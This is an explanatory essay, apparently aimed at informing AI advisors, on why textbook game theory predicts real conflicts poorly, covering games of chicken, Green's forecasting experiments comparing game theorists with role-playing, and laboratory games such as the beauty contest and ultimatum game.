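# Why textbook strategic reasoning fails in live political conflict, and what AI advisors should learn

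## What does textbook strategic reasoning assume?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in a 1944 book, and economists and political scientists have since used it to analyse auctions, elections, arms races and wars. A strategist who uses it writes the conflict down as a game, solves the game, and makes the move that the solution prescribes. Textbook strategic reasoning means following this procedure and assuming that the written game matches the real conflict.

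That assumption often fails in live political conflict. The parties hide what they want, argue about what is at stake and change the terms halfway through. People who know the theory well often predict and act little better than people who do not. This matters for AI because people now ask language models (AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) for advice on negotiations and crises, and these models learn partly from textbook game theory.

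### A game of chicken

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2012), in *Economic Fables*, defines a game by its players, the choices available to each, the result of every combination of those choices, and how each player ranks the results. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and it need not stand for money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions winning and feeling guilt as outcomes that a player may also value.

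Suppose two governments, A and B, have troops on the same strip of disputed land. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hold its position or concede. If both concede, they divide the land and neither gains an advantage. If one holds and the other concedes, the first takes the land and the second loses it, along with some prestige. If both hold, they fight. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

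| | B concedes | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 0, 0 | −1, +2 |
| **A holds** | +2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B concedes, A's best reply is to hold, since 2 is more than 0. If B holds, A's best reply is to concede, since −1 is more than −10. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. The two obvious equilibria in chicken are that A holds and B concedes, or the reverse. Mutual concession, the outcome a mediator would probably want, is not an equilibrium, because either side could then gain by holding.

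If A does not know B's move, its best choice depends on p, the chance that B holds. Holding gives A 2 if B concedes and −10 if B holds, an average of 2 − 12p. Conceding gives A 0 if B concedes and −1 if B holds, an average of −p. Holding is therefore better only when 2 − 12p is greater than −p, which means p is below 2/11, or about 18%. If p is 10%, A expects 0.8 from holding and −0.1 from conceding, so it should hold. If p is 30%, A expects −1.6 from holding and −0.3 from conceding, so it should concede.

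In a third equilibrium, each side holds with probability 2/11, which leaves the other indifferent between its two moves. They then fight about 3% of the time. Generals don't decide on war at random, but the economist Roger Myerson (1992), in *Value of Game Theory*, offers a sensible reading of such solutions, in which each player acts on small private considerations that the other cannot observe, so the choice looks random from outside.

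With three equilibria, the mathematics does not determine which one the players will reach. Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, thought that formal deduction could not settle this, just as it could not prove that a joke is funny. People settle it through precedent, culture or some conspicuous feature of the situation, which a strategist has to learn about from outside the mathematics.

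Schelling's best-known idea is that a player can gain by giving up an option. A commitment visibly removes a player's own option to back down. Suppose A destroys the only road by which its troops could leave, and B sees it happen. This removes the row of the table in which A concedes. B now chooses between −10 for holding and −1 for conceding, so its best reply is to concede, and A collects 2. Even if B is not certain that A is stuck, by the arithmetic above it should concede if it puts the chance that A will hold above 2/11.

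*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005), the Nobel committee's background paper, adds two conditions. The step must be irreversible or very hard to undo, and the other side must not have taken such a step itself. If A and B both destroy their roads, each gets −10.

A can also make a gentler commitment, to hold only if B holds. B then gets −10 from holding and 0 from conceding, so B concedes, A concedes too, and the land stays at peace. The threat can work even if A might not carry it out. If A would fight back with probability r, B's average payoff from holding is 2 − 12r, which falls below 0 once r exceeds one in six.

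A signal is a statement or act by which a player tries to tell an opponent what it wants or will do. Unlike a commitment, a signal may leave the payoff table unchanged. If A's president vows on television never to withdraw, A can still withdraw. The vow can work only by making B think A is more likely to hold, and B knows that a bluffing president would make the same vow. A promise that would be humiliating to break falls between a signal and a commitment, because it lowers A's payoff from conceding.

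### The five assumptions

All of this follows from the table. To carry the answer from the table to a real dispute, a strategist has to make five assumptions:

1. The strategist knows the players and their options.
2. The strategist knows the payoffs, and they stay the same.
3. Everyone sees the same game.
4. Opponents choose their best reply.
5. The rules stay fixed.

The rules of chess fix the players and their options. In a territorial dispute, the analyst has to decide whether "B" is one player, or a president, a parliament and an army that want different things. The solution can't contain an option the analyst left out, but it is impossible to include every option. If each of two sides has ten separate measures that it can take or leave, each has 1,024 possible plans, and a table pairing those plans has more than a million cells. Peter Bennett, who worked on extensions of game theory,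 found four things missing from its classic models: this combinatorial complexity, differing perceptions, change over time, and links between issues, such as when a government refuses to yield on a border because it is also bargaining over trade.

The payoffs are even harder to establish, because the facts of a case seldom include them. Rubinstein points out that the analyst usually supplies them, often by assuming that each player cares only about its own money. In *Greek negotiations*, the economist Vladimir Gligorov (2015) wrote "No payoffs, no game", and then had to infer the payoffs from the parties' behavior.

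Small errors in these payoffs can make A badly misjudge what B will do. Suppose A assumes that B values a fight at −10, but B actually values it at −4. B will then hold as long as it puts the chance of A's holding below 40%, more than double the limit A calculated. Or suppose that backing down would bring down B's government, so B values it at −12. Holding is then B's best reply whatever A does, so B won't back down however visibly A commits itself. The Academy notes in a footnote that when humiliation is worse than war for both sides, the game changes from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leads to an outcome that both dislike.

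The assumption that everyone sees the same game requires more than each player knowing it. Each must also know that the others know it, know that they know that, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Myerson derives it from the principle that social scientists should not think themselves cleverer than the people they study, and so must assume that those people know everything in the model, including that the others know it. That principle is fair for a scholar who looks at a dispute from outside, but a strategist inside the dispute has written one payoff table, and the opponent may well have written another.

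The assumption about best replies combines two assumptions. The first is rationality, which in the theory means only that players do what is best given their beliefs. Rubinstein stresses that those beliefs need not be reasonable. Nash equilibrium adds the second assumption, that the beliefs are correct. In the game above, if A and B each believe there is a 10% chance that the other will hold, each does best by holding given that belief, and two rational governments go to war. People also fall short of rationality in the ordinary sense. Level-k reasoning, for example, describes players who think only a few steps ahead.

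Textbook strategic reasoning assumes known rules for who moves when, what counts as a move and when the game ends. Parliaments, courts and armies can change all three during a conflict, and a losing party has an incentive to try.

Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, quotes a list that the game theorist Martin Shubik drew up in 1975 of what formal theory assumes. The players have complete information about their environment and perceive it perfectly. They have well-defined goals, which do not change during play. They calculate accurately and at virtually no cost. Shubik called these assumptions "peculiarly rationalistic". He thought they might suit backgammon or chess and could help to approximate a market, but found it much harder to imagine them capturing a family quarrel or the bargaining over an international treaty. The list does not include fixed rules,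 perhaps because game theorists take them for granted.

The theory can also represent ignorance. In the late 1960s John Harsanyi showed how to model players who do not know each other's payoffs. The analyst treats each player as one of several possible types and gives each type a probability. Suppose A thinks there is a chance q that B is of the type that never backs down. Committing is then worth 2 − 12q to A on average, which is better than certain surrender, worth −1, if q is below one quarter. James Fearon's bargaining model of war also uses this kind of private information. Myerson cites a proof that a modeller can in principle always add enough types to represent every relevant uncertainty the players have about each other, but warns that the model quickly becomes very complex.

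So the fact that real opponents have secrets does not refute game theory, but it makes the theory hard to apply. Harsanyi's method does not provide the value of q, and B's behaviour depends on what B thinks A's value of q is. Whether people in a crisis can fill in such a model well enough to benefit from it depends more on them than on the mathematics.

### What is the theory for?

Game theorists disagree about whether anyone should try to apply the theory. Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff recommended it to managers in their book *Co-opetition* (1996), arguing that it reveals parts of a situation that people would otherwise ignore. Nalebuff went further in *The game maven of New Haven*, published in strategy+business, predicting benefits for "business, politics, and everyday life".

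Nalebuff's favourite case is Holland Sweetener, which spent $50 million on a plant to compete with Monsanto in the market for the sweetener aspartame. Coca-Cola and Pepsi used the new competitor to get $200 million in savings from Monsanto, but gave Holland Sweetener almost no business. Nalebuff thinks the company should have recognised that it was selling competition itself and demanded a contract before building the plant.

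This is good advice, but it hardly depends on solving a game. Nalebuff grants that business has no explicit rules and that competitors may not even be playing the same game, so two of the five assumptions fail. The method in *Co-opetition* is a checklist for finding a better game to play: who is playing, what each player adds, which rules could change, what tactics are available, and how far the game extends.

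Rubinstein denies that game theory yields any practical advice, and he would not hire a game theorist as a strategic adviser. He sees a model as a fable, which may change how somebody looks at the world but which nobody consults about what to do tomorrow. In Sophie Roell's interview for *The best books on Game Theory*, he said he had never seen a game theorist give advice, based on the theory, that was more useful than a layman's. In a 2013 article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, he criticized commentators who called the euro crisis a game of chicken. He wrote that the label is no deeper than calling the crisis a Greek tragedy, yet people take it for science.

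Supporters and skeptics of game theory both cite the 1994 auction in which the US government sold about $7 billion worth of radio frequencies. Game theorists had helped to design it, and the press celebrated it as a triumph for the theory. Rubinstein, who knew some of the designers, thinks they relied on basic intuition and on trials with human participants. The case cannot settle whether the theory helped, because nobody ran the auction without the game theorists, and their advice may have been good because they are clever.

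Rubinstein also goes too far when he tells Roell that the theory *categorically* cannot help, because this rules out in advance the kind of evidence that might show otherwise. Myerson's more modest defence is easier to accept. He treats modelling as a way of thinking, in which the modeller starts with a simple model, lets critics name what it omits, and then builds another. But someone who must answer an ultimatum within days may not have time to get beyond the first model.

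### What would count as failure?

In *Review of Co-opetition by Adam M. Brandenburger and Barry J. Nalebuff*, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (1997) separated three questions that enthusiasts had treated as one: whether game theory can suggest strategies nobody had thought of, whether it can forecast what would happen if somebody tried them, and whether managers who use it make better decisions. He allowed that it might well do the first. Textbook reasoning can therefore succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at another.

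Textbook strategic reasoning can produce a wrong forecast. Green measured accuracy by the share of predictions that matched the parties' actual decisions. But even a correct forecast can be of little use if it comes with no idea of how to respond.

Textbook strategic reasoning can also recommend a losing move, one that earns less against real opponents than another available move. In an example from Rubinstein, an airline loses two travellers' identical souvenirs and asks each traveller separately to name a value between $180 and $300. It pays both the lower figure, plus $5 to whoever named it and minus $5 to the other. Each traveller earns more by going slightly below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to say $180. Rubinstein put the problem to more than 13,000 people, and about a fifth gave that answer. Against a randomly chosen respondent, a claim of $180 could earn at most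 $185, while a claim of $298 or $299 would earn $262 on average. The respondents were not playing for money, which weakens the result somewhat, but the gap is large.

A single bad outcome does not prove a move wrong. If there really is a 10% chance that B will hold, A is right to hold, even though this will lead to war one time in ten. Judging moves therefore requires many cases, or many runs of the same case.

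Finally, the advice can leave its user worse off than no advice would have. Testing for this requires comparing people who have the advice with similar people who don't. Armstrong proposed such an experiment, in which some teams would work from *Co-opetition*, others from established procedures such as brainstorming and role-playing, and the rest from their own habits. Armstrong had searched for direct evidence that game theory improves predictions and found none. In the review, Armstrong also challenged game theorists to forecast the outcomes of real conflicts, and bet that people acting out the roles of the parties would forecast them better.

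## Do game theorists predict real conflicts better than other people?

Game theorists probably don't predict real conflicts better than other people, judging by experiments by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. Across eight real conflicts, game theorists correctly picked the parties' decision 31% of the time, as did students relying on their own judgement. Other students, who acted out the conflicts in groups, reached the actual decision 62% of the time. However, the experiments are small, and the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita reports far better results from a computer model based on game theory.

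Green opens his 2002 paper with a story from New Zealand, where the government was breaking up its electricity monopoly. Contact Energy, one of the new companies, wanted to know how its competitors would behave, so its executives played the managers of the rival generators in a series of trading simulations. The simulated managers behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the result. They then turned to game theory, which a Contact manager described as "no help at all". The real market later behaved as it had in the simulations.

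### Six conflicts

For a proper test, Green used six real conflicts, most of them under invented names:

- Dutch artists occupied a museum to demand state support for artists who could not sell their work. The government gave in.
- Philco, an appliance manufacturer, asked a supermarket chain to sell its products under an unusual discount scheme. The chain agreed.
- American football players threatened to strike unless team owners gave them 55% of gross revenue. They struck for most of the regular season.
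- Managers at British Steel argued over whether to buy expensive new plants. They bought two.
- Nurses in New Zealand went on strike because colleagues had received larger raises. They reached a settlement with management.
- The board of Upjohn, a drug company, had to respond when regulators wanted its drug Panalba off the market. The company kept selling the drug and fought the ban.

For each conflict, forecasters read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list of three to six. Green emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 of them made a total of 99 forecasts. Students and a few others made 207 forecasts using unaided judgement.

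A third set of forecasts came from simulated interaction, in which people play the parties to a conflict and the group's decision counts as its forecast. Each player read about a single role before reading about the conflict. The players then met and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, typically within an hour. The 933 players, mostly students, produced 158 forecasts.

Averaged over the six conflicts, the game theorists' forecasts were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for unaided judgement and 64% for simulated interaction. Choosing from the lists at random would have been right about 27% of the time.

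The game theorists' lead over the students came almost entirely from Panalba, where 84% of the game theorists were right, compared with 34% of the unaided forecasters and 76% of the simulated boards. Panalba was unusual because the directors did not face anyone from the regulator or the public. A forecaster who assumed that the directors would choose the most profitable option would have been right. Green draws here on the economist Herbert Gintis, who argues that people behave like self-interested calculators in anonymous markets but quite differently when they deal with each other directly.

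Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, removed Panalba and recalculated. In the remaining five conflicts, people with opposed interests had to deal with each other. Game theorists scored 28% on these, unaided judgement 27% and simulated interaction 61%. The exclusion is suspicious because Armstrong advocates role-playing and dropped his rivals' best case after seeing the results. But he had argued in print a year earlier that role-playing works best when parties interact, and simulated interaction is well ahead with or without Panalba.

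### Conflicts that game theorists might prefer

Ido Erev, Alvin Roth, Robert Slonim and Greg Barron suggested in a commentary on the 2002 study that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict than on others, and Paul Goodwin suggested the same in another. Green (2005) tried to find out which types in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. He looked at five studies in which game theorists had made or discussed predictions about real conflicts, and inferred that game theorists favoured civil unrest, responses to a new competitor, disputes over a shared resource, and contests between a few parties who know each other and will meet again.

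He then added three conflicts to fit. An employee of a New Zealand students' association disputed the pay grade her new manager had given her job. Alltel, an American telephone company, made a hostile bid for its smaller rival CenturyTel in 2001. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Saudi Arabia called the two sides together, and Syria released more water.

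The game theorists improved to 39% on these three, compared with 33% for unaided judgement and 63% for simulated interaction. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight interactive conflicts, after Green added more student forecasts and recoded one ambiguous answer.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students and other novices | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
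| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Supermarket scheme | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Neither having more experience nor spending more time made the game theorists' forecasts more accurate. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, and the rest 29%. Forecasts that took 40 minutes or more were right 30% of the time, and quicker ones 34%.

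These results would surprise most people. Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others with an interest in conflict to guess how accurate the forecasts would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction and 30% for novices.

The gap widens if a manager collects several forecasts and goes with the most common one, as managers normally would. The game theorists' most common forecast was correct in three of the eight conflicts, while the most common result of the simulated interactions was correct in all but the artists' sit-in.

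Counting only exact hits gives no credit for near misses. In the 2002 study, 88% of the game theorists foresaw that the football players would strike, but they split evenly over how long the strike would last. To credit such forecasts, Green had five people rate how useful each possible answer would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. The game theorists' forecasts averaged 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for random choice, and the simulated interactions averaged 6.6. Some of the game theorists' forecasts were far off, such as the majority view that British Steel would buy no new plants.

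### Was the test fair?

Several game theorists objected to the exercise before it began. One told Green that the outcome depends on the psychology of the players, "which is not the object of mathematics". Another wrote that recognising a situation as a game of chicken reveals interesting things about it but doesn't predict what real players will do. Six in all thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to these problems, and four said they had too little information. One of those four wanted to know more about the parties' preferences and institutions before building a model.

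In a commentary on the 2002 study, the forecasting researcher G. Wright said that game theory forecasts general market behaviour and laboratory games better than one-off conflicts, according to the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). Later work by Erev and Roth measures the theory's value in the laboratory by asking how many pairs of people one would have to watch playing a game before their average behaviour predicted a new pair better than the theory does. A strategist facing an ultimatum can't watch a hundred earlier pairs receive the same one, so a theory could score well on this measure and still be of little help in a crisis.

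According to the blog post, another commentator, Bolton, objected that nobody can design a good role-play without knowing game theory. The designer must decide who the parties are and what they might choose, which resembles the first step of writing down a game. But the designer doesn't have to put numbers on payoffs or solve the game, and the textbook method is most likely to go wrong in those steps.

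Green did not pay the game theorists. Armstrong defends this on the grounds that volunteers are likely to be the keenest and most capable, and that a review of ten studies found little sign that money improves judgemental forecasts. Green adds that he had promised to publish their names, which gave them a reason to try hard. These arguments are mostly convincing, although 72 of those who declined said they were too busy, and being busy may be a sign of ability.

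A bigger problem is that the game theorists spent only about 40 minutes per conflict on average, including the reading. Nine of the twelve who answered a follow-up question said more time would not have changed their forecasts, but 40 minutes is not long enough to work out the payoffs of a dozen nurses, managers and mediators and solve the resulting game. Green had five economics students rate the game theorists' explanations from 0 to 10 for signs that they had applied game theory, and the average was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of the theory were right 48% of the time, against 33% for the others, a difference that could easily be luck. By 2005 Green accepted that he had no evidence that anyone had built a formal model. He had measured how well game theorists predict when asked, which is what matters to someone thinking of hiring one, but not how well a carefully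 built model would predict.

Armstrong suspected that the game theorists' small lead in the 2002 study came from general experience of the world rather than from game theory. But experience made little difference in Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, which compared 106 forecasts by experts on conflict with 169 by novices on the same eight conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices or than guessing, and the more experienced experts did no better than the rest.

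Simulated interaction came first in all eight conflicts. That is a small sample, but such a result would rarely happen by luck if the methods were equally good, and Armstrong found that leaving out any one of the original five made little difference. However, the researchers did not choose the conflicts at random. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, admits that researchers who work with past events may pick the ones whose outcomes surprised people, which would make any expert look bad. Green checked for this by comparing the conflicts that game theorists found easy with those they found hard, and simulated interaction reduced their errors by about the same proportion in both groups. The football case also could not have been chosen for its surprising outcome, because Armstrong ran the role-plays before the negotiations and published his prediction of a strike in a newspaper on July 8, 1982,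 well before it happened.

Only one of the eight conflicts, the Euphrates dispute, involves two governments on the edge of war. Of the other seven, six are commercial or employment disputes and one is a domestic protest. The game theorists did best on the Euphrates dispute, where six of their eight forecasts were right. Eight forecasts are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying the 31% average to international crises.

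The test also measured forecasts rather than advice. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replies that game theory's other uses may be ill-founded if it cannot forecast. That is fair for textbook strategic reasoning, since a player can't find a best reply without some idea of what the opponent will do. But a strategist mostly needs to know how an opponent would respond to each of several moves, and Green asked only what happened after the move the parties made. Game theory might also help someone notice an option, as Armstrong allowed in 1997, but these experiments could not have detected that.

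Finally, the researchers were not neutral. Armstrong had publicly bet on role-playing, and he and his colleagues supplied 119 of the 158 simulated interactions in the 2002 study. He also expected reviewers to reject such an unwelcome paper, so he arranged with the journal's editor to promise Green that the journal would accept it if Green gave reasonable answers to the reviewers' substantive concerns. None of this makes the results wrong, and Green published his materials. Both men asked game theorists to repeat the work or propose better cases, and Armstrong reported in 2002 that no one had answered his appeals for cases.

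### Bueno de Mesquita's model

In Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, Bueno de Mesquita agrees that experts are poor forecasters but draws the opposite conclusion about game theory. He asks experts who wants to influence a decision, what outcome each player now advocates, how much clout each has, how focused each is on this issue compared with others (its salience), and how flexible each is. A computer model then uses these answers, rather than the experts' own forecasts, to predict what the players will do.

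A simple calculation shows why these inputs might be informative. Suppose a government is deciding how much of a disputed strip of land to give up, on a scale from 0 to 100. The army wants 0, the president 60 and parliament 80. The army has an influence of 40 and a salience of 0.9, the president 50 and 0.4, and parliament 30 and 0.8. Multiplying influence by salience gives weights of 36, 20 and 24, and the weighted average of the three positions is 39. If the army cared half as much, the average would rise to about 50, even though nobody's position had changed. Bueno de Mesquita's model goes well beyond this average. It simulates how the players deal with each other over time and what they believe about each other, and produces a range of outcomes with probabilities.

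He writes that the CIA, academic specialists and others credit methods like this with about 90% accuracy over large samples, and that some of the forecasts were peer-reviewed and published well before the outcome. That figure would settle the question in favour of game theory if it measured the same thing as Green's.

It is hard to know whether Bueno de Mesquita's 90% success rate means he predicts conflicts better than other people, because his essay does not list the cases, explain what counted as a correct forecast, or give a simpler method's score on the same questions. A 90% success rate is impressive when a forecaster has to choose among four equally plausible outcomes, but much less so when governments usually do what everyone expects. His most fully described example is a May 2010 forecast that President Mubarak's regime in Egypt faced replacement within a year. Mubarak fell the following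 February. But Bueno de Mesquita made that forecast to the portfolio committee of an investment group, using a different model, and outsiders cannot check what else he told clients in private. In the same essay, he warns against judging a method by selected successes or failures.

It is also unclear how much the game theory contributes to the model's accuracy. The experts supply most of what Green's game theorists lacked, especially what each player wants and how much it cares. If the accuracy comes mostly from that information, the weighted average above might forecast nearly as well as the full model. A fair test would run both on the same inputs. The method also depends on the experts being right about the players' priorities, which a government in a crisis has good reason to hide. Bueno de Mesquita welcomes forecasting tournaments, and one that included simulated interaction would be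 the most useful for this question.

### Why might acting out a conflict work better?

The role-players were mostly students with no special knowledge, so greater wisdom cannot explain their more accurate forecasts. Having read about the roles does not explain them either. Armstrong gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the artists' sit-in or the supermarket scheme from the decision-makers' point of view before forecasting. These pairs did no better than pairs who had not seen the descriptions.

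Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Students thought through each party's view in nine conflicts and predicted the outcomes. The 27 postgraduates at a naval school were right 31% of the time and the 103 undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups that acted out the roles with each other were right 60% of the time, so the improvement seems to come from the interaction itself.

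Armstrong's explanation is that to predict how a negotiation ends, an analyst has to predict a chain of reactions, starting with B's response to A's proposal, then A's response to that, and so on. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will get four in a row right only 41% of the time. Role-players don't have to predict the fourth step from the start, because they act out the first three before they reach it.

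People are also bad at imagining how a role will affect their decisions. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals about the drug Panalba, 2% said they would go on marketing it and fight the ban. Of the 83 groups he asked to role-play the board, 76% did that, and none withdrew the drug. Meeting as a board seems to matter as well as having the title of board member. In a study by other researchers, 39% of people who voted as absent board members wanted to withdraw the drug, but no board that met did so.

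Armstrong and other editors of a journal were negotiating royalties with its publisher, and he was confident that the two sides would agree. They did not, and both lost as a result. When he later had people act out the negotiation, 42% of the sessions ended without agreement, while only 12% of people giving their opinion expected that outcome.

Simulated interaction was wrong in more than a third of individual sessions, so Armstrong recommends running about ten, using two different descriptions of the conflict. It also seems to lose its advantage when many parties are involved. Students at Washington and Lee University stage mock conventions to predict whom an American party will nominate for president. From 1936 to 1984 they were right 8 times out of 12, and opinion polls taken at about the same time were right equally often.

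*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes an easier method for someone who cannot assemble role-players. An expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present conflict. An administrator, not the expert, then takes the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. On the same eight conflicts, these forecasts were 46% accurate, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies on their own and had direct experience of the closest one. Like simulated interaction, the method relies on what people in conflicts have done rather than on what they ought to do, though it is less accurate overall.

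A good forecast is useful only if decision-makers believe it. Armstrong, citing David Halberstam's history of the Vietnam War, recounts that senior American officers used role-playing to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing would be better than either limited or unlimited bombing. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing.

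## When does the equilibrium move win, and when does it lose?

The equilibrium move wins reliably in games like two-player poker, where it does well whatever the opponent does. It often loses in games where it succeeds only if the other players have also worked out the equilibrium, because most people haven't. Laboratory games show this more clearly than strikes or takeovers because the experimenter fixes the players, options, prizes and rules. If the equilibrium move still loses, the cause must be how people value the prizes or how they reason.

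### Poker and auctions

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an attacker can cross a border by a northern or a southern pass, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The attacker gains 3 points by crossing the northern pass if it is unguarded, 1 point by crossing the southern pass if it is unguarded, and nothing by attacking a guarded pass.

In equilibrium the defender guards the north three times out of four, at random. An attacker who goes north then gets 3 one time in four, and one who goes south gets 1 three times in four, so either way the average is 0.75. The defender can't lose more than that on average, even if the attacker knows the three-in-four rule. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side has a strategy with this kind of guarantee in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If the game treats the two sides alike, a player who uses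 such a strategy will not lose on average.

The guarantee can mean giving up a larger payoff when the opponent plays badly. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is to go north one time in four, which also yields 0.75 whatever the defender does. If the defender guards the north every day, the attacker could get 1 by always going south, but the equilibrium strategy still yields 0.75.

Poker was the great success of this approach. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues solved a two-player form of the game with limited bets, and in 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at the form without limits. Programs can find such strategies by self-play, playing against copies of themselves and adjusting. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that, with enough computing power, self-play can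 in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. Poker meets four of the five assumptions, because the players, options, payoffs and rules are known and both sides see the same game even though they hide their cards. The fifth, that opponents choose their best reply, is unnecessary because an opponent's mistakes cannot leave the player with less than the strategy guarantees.

Auctions are another kind of success for equilibrium reasoning. When a government sells radio frequencies, it publishes the rules, registers the bidders and decides what counts as a bid, so the players, options and rules are about as fixed as they can be outside a board game. But the payoffs are unknown, because companies don't disclose what a licence is worth to them, and the companies may also bid badly.

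A good design can make both problems matter less. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a company that values a licence at $100 million should bid exactly that, whatever it thinks of its rivals. Bidding $120 million instead changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $100 million and $120 million, and then the company overpays. Bidding $80 million changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $80 million and $100 million, and then the company misses the chance to buy the licence for less than it is worth. Game theorists call a move like this dominant, meaning that no other move ever does better, whatever the other players do.

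The American auction of 1994 was more complicated, with bidding on many licences over many rounds, and bidders had no such easy answer. But the government could still test its rules beforehand and enforce them afterwards, which nobody can do for a border dispute.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who described a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces other readers will find prettiest.

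If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. But if everyone reasons that way, the best guess is 22, and repeating the reasoning lowers it to 15, then 10, and so on. It takes ten steps to get below 1. The Nash equilibrium is for every player to guess 0, the only number that nobody would want to abandon if everyone else picked it.

Level-k reasoning stops after a few steps. A level-0 player picks naively, guessing about 50 on average. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0 and guesses 33, a level-2 player replies to level 1 and guesses 22, and so on. The textbook player takes infinitely many steps and assumes that everyone else does the same.

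In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play in four groups for a prize of about $13. Their average guess was just under 37, so the best guess was about 25. Roughly a quarter of them guessed close to 22. Across these groups and three others that aimed at half the average, nobody chose 0 and only 6% of guesses were below 10.

If the average guess is 36, the target is 24, and a guess of 0 misses it by 24. Every guess from 1 to 47 is closer, so the textbook player loses to most of the room, including people who picked 40 without any strategic reasoning. Even one naive player can make 0 a losing guess. If 16 of 18 players guess 0 and one guesses 50, the last player can win the whole prize by guessing 2.

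Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. By the fourth round, the average guess in the two-thirds groups had fallen to between 3 and 17, closer to the equilibrium of 0, but 0 was not the best guess in any round. Most players didn't reason more deeply as they went on. They tended to start from the previous round's average and go about two steps below it, so the guesses fell mainly because players saw the results.

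Skill at another strategic game doesn't seem to help much. In ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, the average guess was 32 and the target was 21.5. Contests in a newspaper and a magazine had lower targets, 12.6 and 14.7, probably because more of their readers knew the puzzle or spent time on it.

Knowing the equilibrium can even do some harm. Among newspaper readers who explained their guesses, almost half had worked out that 0 was the equilibrium. Four-fifths of those readers sensibly chose a higher number because they expected others not to follow the theory. But most of them still guessed below 10, which was too low for targets like those above.

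With only two players, a guess of 0 cannot lose the contest, even against someone who guesses at random. The target is two-thirds of the average, so it lies below the midpoint between the two guesses, and the lower guess always wins. If one player says 0 and the other says 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, which is 10 away from the first guess and 20 away from the second.

Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), in *The two-person beauty contest*, tested this version on students and on audiences at economics and psychology conferences. Only 10% of the students and 37% of the professionals chose 0. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategizing with AI* that the professionals' average guess was 22 with two players and 19 with eighteen, so many of them apparently did not notice that 0 was a safe choice in the two-player game. An advisor who solved the game would have helped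 most of them.

People can learn the safe answer if they get enough information. In Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, students played the two-person game ten times with the same partner. In the last round, 74% of those who had seen their partner's number after every round chose 0, compared with 26% of those who had learned only whether they had won. A government that does badly in a negotiation is often closer to the second group, because it knows the result but not what the other side was thinking.

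### Small offers and early stops

Players in the beauty contest all want the prize, but players in the ultimatum game care about more than money. One player proposes how to split, say, $10, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1, so the textbook move is to offer very little.

Werner Güth and two colleagues first ran this experiment in 1982, and many others have repeated it. Proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders turn down offers below 20% about half the time. If half of responders reject $1 out of $10 and one in ten rejects $4, a proposer earns $4.50 on average by offering $1 and $5.40 by offering $4.

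The responders who reject the offer may well be choosing their best reply, if they would rather lose a dollar than accept an insult. The assumption about payoffs is what fails. A theorist can correct the payoff table by adding a penalty for being insulted, but has to watch people play to find out how large it is.

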